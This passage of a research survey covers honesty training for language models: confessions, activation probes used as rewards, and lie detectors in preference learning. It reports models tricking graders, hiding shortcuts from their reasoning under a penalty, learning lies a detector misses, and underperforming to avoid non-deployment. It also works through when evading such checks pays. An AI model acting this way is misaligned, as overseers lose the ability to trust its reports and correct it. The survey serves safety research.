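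| Honesty under orders to conceal, in percentage points | 5 | 48 | 5 |
| Rejects wrong answers it would never give | Not scored | 89% | 89% |
| Rejects wrong answers it does give | Not scored | 27% | 47% |

Training on the model's own mistakes preserved its accuracy, but the honesty no longer carried over to situations where the model was under pressure. Similarly, only the model trained on supplied answers reliably revealed its hidden objective.

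Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations. The first is that a model may believe its own mistakes, so admitting them differs from admitting a lie. But mistakes the model made 13% of the time on average worked no better than those it made 65% of the time. The second is that the model might have learned only to disown its own answers. The table counts against this, because both models rejected answers from elsewhere equally often.

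A third possibility, based on Li and colleagues' results, is that training a model on mistakes it already makes doesn't make it much less truthful, so the second reply has little dishonesty to correct. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, and it used one model and mostly one random seed. Supplied answers also differ from the model's own in two ways at once, because they come from outside the model and it gives them almost no credence.

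One way to avoid damaging a model is to train a separate copy and use it only for questioning. When Li and colleagues showed their trained model transcripts from the original GPT-4.1, it detected hidden objectives slightly less well and revealed noticeably fewer details, and cover stories became more effective. The copy was also no longer reporting on itself, because the original model had taken the actions.

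*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the honest reporter from the main model more neatly. It puts the reporter in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour.

### Confessions with a separate reward

Besides correcting particular lies, developers hope to create a part of the model's output where lying is never rewarded. The model might then use that part to report what it would hide in an ordinary answer, even about matters the training never covered.

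OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks for a report with three parts:

- the instructions and objectives that the answer should have satisfied;
- an analysis of whether it satisfied each one;
- any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

Another model scores the report only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task can keep that reward and gain more by admitting that it cheated.

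Suppose a model has cheated. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts a truthful admission, and q the chance that it accepts a denial. If an accepted report earns a reward of 1, admitting the cheating has a higher expected reward than denying it when v is greater than q. If the model also lost a reward R for its answer by admitting the cheating, honesty would have the higher expected reward only when v is greater than q + R. With R = 1 that is impossible, because v can't exceed 1.

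Keeping the confession's reward separate from the answer's also protects the answer. If the confession's reward trained the answer too, the model could earn more reward by making obvious mistakes that are easy to report, much as a model scored only on its confidence can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. The protection is incomplete because the model uses the same parameters to write both the answer and the confession.

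Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader earns more reward on average. Afterwards, the model can admit the trick by pointing to it, which is easy to write and easy for the judge to check. If a denial has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, the admission earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

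One experiment used a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. The judge became worse at spotting these failures in the answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet the model eventually admitted to nearly all of its failures. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison model that had the same answer training but no confession training, because learning a trick may itself make a model better at recognising it.

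The argument is weaker for faults that the judge can't find. The judge can check an admission by looking at the fault it names, but may have to examine the whole answer to check a denial. If the judge accepts 95% of truthful admissions and 98% of denials, the model is rewarded more often for denying. The miscounted sentences were an easy case, since anyone can confirm the failure once the model mentions it.

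### What confession training changed

In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That would be about 7% of its misconduct if it misbehaved in 60% of cases, but 22% if it misbehaved in only 20%. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to confess to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

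Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions barely changed. When it had misbehaved, the largest change was that it more often named an objective it had failed to meet, instead of saying it was unsure whether the misconduct had happened.

Training a model to admit its errors and lies is useful to anyone monitoring it, but any improvement in its confessions may reflect greater thoroughness rather than greater honesty. A model that says it is unsure isn't necessarily lying. Evidence of greater honesty would have to come from cases where the model lies in its confessions before training and stops afterwards.

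In one test, the results appeared to get worse after training. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below 50%. Barak and colleagues treat most of these partial admissions as borderline cases, though the motive is probably what a developer would most want to know.

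There is also limited evidence that the separate channel itself helps. According to *Split Personality Training*, Anthropic researchers found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary conversation can improve its self-reports, and that their attempts to add a special channel for honest statements did no better than this general training. One way to measure what OpenAI's channel contributes would be to train a model on the same reports but ask for them in an ordinary follow-up question.

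### Models that were already dishonest

A better test of honesty training is a model that learned to mislead people before researchers studied it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models that often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge they withhold.

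Researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to censored subjects, then asked them 90 questions about censored subjects. In some examples the assistant answered honestly despite an instruction to deceive, and in others it admitted to an earlier deception. This training was among the most reliable ways to increase truthful answers, which suggests that honesty training can reduce lying about subjects it didn't cover.

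Putting 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt also worked well, as did having the model continue plain text instead of replying in a chat. No method removed all the false answers. The models could classify their own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored model, so many of the remaining falsehoods probably didn't come from simple ignorance.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

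Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can learn a lot from this text as long as the model has no incentive to hide anything in it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

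*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from a training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

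If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126, so the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Mentions fell by only about a tenth, far less than the 61% drop in vocabulary, so the model may have begun to describe its shortcuts more briefly or in other words.

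The penalty directly affected what the model wrote about its shortcuts, but affected the shortcuts themselves only indirectly. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra point and loses 2 points if detected. If the grader detects 80% of the shortcuts that the model mentions and 20% of the others, a shortcut earns −0.6 points on average when the model mentions it and 0.6 when it doesn't. Avoiding shortcuts earns 0, so the model scores highest by taking them without mentioning them.

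Confession training rewards a model for admitting a shortcut, but it doesn't discourage the shortcut, because the model keeps the reward for its answer. If a developer used confessions to find misconduct and then penalised it in training, admitting a fault would reduce the model's reward, and the model would again have an incentive to stay silent. To discourage shortcuts without this effect, the developer needs to detect them some other way, such as by running hidden tests on the solution.

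## What happens when the reward or label is read from the model's activations?

Confession training works on what a model writes about itself. A probe instead reads the model's activations, which may contain information that the model doesn't put into words. Unlike the probes used in the search for consistent beliefs, the ones described here learned from outside labels, such as an answer key or the results of a web search. But their readings still come from the model, so training the model can change them by changing the text it writes or the activations that a given text produces.

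Suppose a probe gives each text y a score s(y), and that score is the reward. A policy gradient then moves the parameters in the direction Σ s(y) ∇p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model writes y. This raises the score by making high-scoring texts more likely, although the activations behind each text may drift as a side effect. If the model could write only one text, p would stay at 1 and the sum would be zero, however low the score. Differentiating through the probe and the live model also follows ∇s(y), so it can raise the score without changing the text. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, accepts that simple versions of this second method teach a model to fool the probe. None of the experiments below uses this method.

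### Selecting outputs with a probe

Training doesn't affect a probe's readings if the probe is only used to choose among finished outputs. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) compared this use with several riskier ones in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. Their paper is a student project for a Stanford course, and most of it is about a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The researchers first trained a model on Countdown puzzles, using a program that checked its answers exactly. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the model's reasoning, to predict whether its next answer would be right. On 406 new puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. When the model wrote 16 solutions to each puzzle and the probe picked one, accuracy rose 12.1 percentage points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring half or so of the answers, 98% were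 right. With a model three times as large, the AUROC was 0.97 and selecting answers with the probe raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

Selection is fairly safe because it can't change the outputs very much. Picking the best of 16 makes any given solution at most 16 times as likely. If the model writes a wrong but high-scoring solution once in a million attempts, selection will produce it at most 16 times in a million, while training can make it common.

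Prasad and colleagues, at Goodfire, also found that probes can be better than the model's own written grades for choosing among its attempts to deal with its false claims. The model made 256 attempts for each claim, and choosing with probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by grades. The probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples, but the result suggests that the activations contained information missing from the grades.

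A reading of a model's activations can also be a poor guide for choosing its actions. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a simulated robot whose possible actions were scored by features of its control network. Choosing the highest-scoring actions led to success in one of four episodes, no better than choosing at random. The researchers' own sampling method succeeded in three, and the unmodified system in all four. Four episodes are too few to measure how much choosing by score hurts performance, but they do show that high-scoring actions can be easy to find and still be useless for the task.

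### Rewards read from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues also used probes to train a model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. The process had four steps:

1. The model writes an answer, and a probe marks the factual claims in it.
2. Another probe estimates whether each claim is false.
3. When this probe flags a claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
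4. The frozen original model processes the response, and a probe scores its activations. Retractions and corrections have separate probes.

The reward multiplied the probe's score by the original model's written ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic. Another term kept the ratio of corrections to retractions close to 60 to 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from Google, had supplied the labels for all four probes.

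After 360 updates, the complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This reduction includes the effect of choosing the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. The table divides the reduction into three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points | Needs probes while the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes fewer false claims by default | 10 | No |
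| Corrections in the text lead to fewer false claims later in the answer | 35 | Yes |
| The model corrects or retracts false claims | 13 | Yes |

Only the 10-point gain shows that the trained model became more accurate on its own. Much of the 35-point effect appeared without training, since Prasad and colleagues report an effect of 24.9 points when the original model inserted its own corrections at the places the probes flagged. The corrections may also make the model more cautious. With them, the trained model made 59.1 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Without them, it made 63.4, so the 10-point gain doesn't come from making fewer claims.

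The probes still caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those. In total, about 68 of every 100 false claims were either missed or handled poorly.

Performance on standard tests changed little, though the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Computing the rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

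Gemini both supplied the labels and judged the results. If it repeatedly makes the same mistake, the probes can learn that mistake, the reward can train it into the model, and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Changes in the live model's activations can't affect a reward read from a frozen copy, but a model can still learn to exploit the copy, as Wang's experiments with frozen judges showed. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this, but accept that it might appear with more training. Their experiment can't really test their other conclusion, that changing behaviour was much easier for the model than changing its representations, because the model earned no reward for changing them.

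### Labels influenced by a lie detector

A probe can also influence training indirectly, through the labels. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a deceptive answer if they don't notice the deception, while expensive ones always notice it and prefer the truth. The developer uses a few expensive labels to train a lie detector on a model's activations. The detector then checks the remaining answers and sends suspicious ones to the expensive labellers.

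The researchers simulated these labellers on DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

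An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1 point. Labellers chose between answers with probability proportional to e raised to each answer's score, so they chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time. The same formula gives a 12% chance of choosing a detected lie over the truth, although the paper gives 5%.

Suppose the detector catches a share t of the lies in the dataset. A model that lies without regard to the detector earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. This is more than the 1 point for the truth only if t is below one third. But if the model's own lies go undetected more often than those in the dataset, lying can earn more than the truth at much higher values of t. It does so whenever more than two thirds of the model's lies go undetected.

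Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two methods, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is an on-policy method in which a reward model (a network trained to predict the labellers' scores) scores new answers from Llama. DPO is an off-policy method that learns directly from the stored pairs of answers. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Method | Lies the detector caught in the dataset | Deceptive answers after training |
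|---|---|---|
| On-policy (GRPO) | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy (GRPO) | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy (DPO) | 82% | 15% |

With the on-policy method, most answers were deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies. The threshold for a model that ignores the detector is far lower, at one-third, so these models must have learned to tell lies that the detector was unusually likely to miss. With the off-policy method, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

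Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. An on-policy model tries many answers to each question and learns which score well, while an off-policy model sees only one fixed pair. A more accurate reward model generally made the on-policy results worse, possibly because it imitates the labelling process more closely and so copies the detector's mistakes more precisely.

The strength of the KL penalty mattered much more when the detector caught about 70% of the lies than when it caught about 90%. At 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with the penalty coefficient β below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. The penalty reduces deception only because the reference model was fairly honest to begin with.

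A developer can catch more lies by accepting more false alarms. When the detector wrongly flagged 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1%, it caught 91% of lies, up from about 68%. In these experiments, that was enough to move from the dangerous range to the safer one. However, more false alarms also mean more work for the expensive labellers.

Even then, as long as the detector misses some lies, a model can score higher by telling only those lies than by being honest. The honest models were honest because training didn't lead them to such lies or because the KL penalty limited how far training could change them. Such lies might still emerge with a more capable model or a longer training run. Cundy and Gleave tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on one dataset and found no clear trend with size.

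They recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty that keeps the model close to an honest one, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. The detector may also remain useful after training. Many of the deceptive model's answers scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

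### The probe as the whole reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried using their correctness probe as the only reward. The program that checked the answers recorded accuracy but didn't affect training. The probe read activations from a reference copy of the model, which they replaced with the latest version each round, so the activations were nearly current. They did two runs, one starting from the model they had fitted the probe on and the other from an earlier version that hadn't had reinforcement learning.

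| Update | Fitted model: probe score | Accuracy | Earlier model: probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% | 0.47 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% | 0.86 | 19% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% | 0.96 | 22% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% | 0.99 | 20% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% | 0.99 | 17% |

The probe had raised accuracy by 12.1 points as a selector, but using it as a reward lowered the fitted model's accuracy by 25 points. Stopping training early would have avoided the loss but gained almost nothing, because accuracy never rose much above its starting level.

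The probe's AUROC of 0.98 measures how well it ranked the answers the model was writing at the time of the test. In those answers, a certain style of reasoning often went with a correct result, and the probe had partly learned to recognise that style. Training then strengthened the style but not the arithmetic. For example, when asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, one trained model gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

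We can't conclude from these two projects that Goodfire's training succeeded because its probes read a frozen copy. The style of an answer is visible in its text, so probes reading a frozen copy might have rewarded it too. The projects also differ in model size, task, probe design and the other terms in the reward. A direct test would be to repeat one of them and change only the source of the activations.

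Yeung and Ramaswamy describe three safer ways to use a probe during training, but tested only two. The table also includes the extremes for comparison.

| Use of the probe | Tested | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best of 16 finished solutions | Yes | +12.1 points |
| Provides the baseline for the true reward | No | None expected on average |
| Chooses which half of the samples to train on | Yes | +1.5 points, not significant |
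| Multiplies the true reward | Yes | +2.8 points, not significant |
| Is the whole reward | Yes | −25 points |

Policy gradient methods subtract a baseline from each reward, usually the group's mean reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose using the average probe score of the other solutions to the same puzzle instead. That average doesn't depend on the solution being scored, so subtracting it adds nothing to the update on average, for the same reason that training on exact samples doesn't. The probe can therefore change how noisy the updates are, but the model can't earn more reward by raising its probe scores.

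In the version that multiplies the two rewards, the checking program gives a right answer 1 and a wrong one at most 0.1. This caps the total reward for a wrong answer at 0.1, whatever the probe's score. But a right answer can still get less than a wrong one. With a probe score of 0.05, a right answer gets only 0.05, while a wrong answer with a probe score of 1 can get 0.1. Accuracy stayed stable in the experiment.

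Training on samples selected using the probe changed the model's behavior more than its accuracy. The average number of answers it gave per puzzle fell from 1.83 to 0.91.

All three designs need an exact way to check answers, because that check supplies the true reward. Yet Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that the designs matter most for tasks with no such check. The designs make it safer to add a probe to an outside reward, but the work doesn't establish how a probe could safely replace one.

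### Does a probe keep its meaning after training?

A probe fitted before training may give misleading readings afterwards, even if it played no part in the reward. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's project, a probe fitted before ordinary training with the checking program did only slightly worse on the trained model than a newly fitted one, with an AUROC of 0.953 compared with 0.982.

Prasad and colleagues tested their reward probes on the trained Gemma's own activations. In the one training run they checked, selecting responses with these readings worked about as well as selecting with readings from the frozen original. This is useful because a developer doesn't have to keep both models running.

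A probe's readings can also fail in a way that makes the model seem to be hiding the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on these conversations could be detecting either one. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so if the probe detects the expected answer, it will get the true bit wrong almost every time.

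Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still easy to read from the activations, although the first probe's low score might have suggested that training had erased or hidden it.

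Fitting a new probe after every change can create the same confusion. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B under 14 instructions about how to treat rivals, without changing its parameters. When he fitted a new probe on conversations with allies for each instruction, its AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The AUROC of a single frozen probe ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on conversations with allies. Testing a lie detector only on honest examples therefore can't show whether it will work on lies.

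But a frozen probe isn't always better. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The AUROC of a frozen probe from the original game fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

Jayabahu's positive result is narrower than it may seem. In the main game, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than a conclusion the model reached. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples, and these included labelled lies. A developer may not have labelled lies for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

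A property that a probe can read may also have little influence on what the model does. When Jayabahu added the direction found by the better probe to the activations of the lying Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest that rewarding a model through a probe can strengthen that influence. Before that training, adding their probe's direction changed accuracy no more than adding a random one. Afterwards, it raised accuracy by 8 points more than a random one did, but only at one of the three strengths they tried. With about 100 test cases, that difference could easily be chance.

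### Natural language autoencoders

A probe measures only the property its designers chose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for turning activations into ordinary text, without labels for what the activations mean. It uses two additional models, both based on the one under study. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic explains that the reconstructor is needed because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check the description directly.

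Training minimises the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning with −‖h − R(z)‖² as its reward. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0.

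The model under study doesn't change, so the activations are a fixed target. But the reward for a description also depends on the reconstructor, which keeps learning. If the verbalizer swapped the words "Russian" and "Spanish" in every description and the reconstructor learned the swap, the reconstruction error would stay the same even though those descriptions would be wrong. Peer prediction has the same weakness.

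To keep the words close to their usual meanings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both models before reinforcement learning on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that had produced each activation. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A KL penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting away from readable text. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

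The researchers checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the drop didn't grow during training, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. They expect that enough further training would produce a private code.

The descriptions also became more informative on tests where the researchers knew what the activations should contain, though some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. But the descriptions made many false claims about the text the model was reading, and training didn't reduce the rate. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions for several nearby words were more often true. False details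 can survive training because they may still help the reconstructor. For example, naming the wrong Korean king still conveys that the text is about Korean history.

Anthropic's researchers have used the method to find things that don't appear in a model's output. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that its activations represented the user as a likely Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

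The researchers also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions showed these signs in more than 5% of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its own writing. The signs became more common when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and less common when they weakened it. This supports using the descriptions as a relative measure, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks a test is 20% likely.

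The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a large training run would be impractical. For now, it is better suited to inspecting a model than to supplying rewards.

### The dispute over training on these signals

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on signals from a model's activations. Opponents want to keep these signals as an independent test. If training removes a bad behaviour, a developer can still look for traces of it in the model's written reasoning and then in its activations. Once training has also used the activations, a reassuring reading may mean that the model has improved or that the probe no longer works, and the developer may have no other way to tell which. One reason for concern is the penalty that taught Google's model not to mention its shortcuts.

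Opponents also worry that if the method reduces an embarrassing behaviour, companies may adopt it before anyone has checked whether it damages the tools used for safety testing.

Supporters reply that all training relies on imperfect measures, including human ratings, and that only experiments can show whether activations are a worse choice. Without activations, it may also be hard to specify goals such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching.

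Goodfire argues that the danger depends on the method. Its essay gives the example of a model that learns mathematics from solutions written in pirate slang. If a developer removes the known "pirate" direction from each update, the model learns to represent the slang another way, because training still rewards it. Goodfire wants methods that avoid "fighting" the training process like this. In its work on false claims, the model could earn the reward by correcting its mistakes, which the developers wanted it to do.

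That argument is persuasive when the desired behaviour is the easiest way to earn the reward. It is less reassuring for deception, because under Cundy and Gleave's labels an undetected lie always earned the highest reward.

Goodfire also proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. This works only if the two sets fail in different ways. In the Stanford project, for example, a second probe fitted to the same answers could easily have learned the same style of reasoning and marked the same wrong solutions as correct.

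Some supporters also distinguish between training against a fixed probe and refitting the probe repeatedly during training. If the probe is fixed, researchers may be able to recover the information afterwards by fitting a new one. Repeated refitting is riskier because it may push the model to hide the information from any probe of that kind. None of the experiments described here compared the two methods.

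The closest thing to an independent test is Goodfire's false-claim probe, which flagged claims but didn't score the model's responses. On the trained model, 85% of the claims it flagged were false. But this probe was trained on Gemini's labels, as the reward probes were, so the result provides little evidence about whether a lie detector or another unrelated tool would still work on the model after this training.
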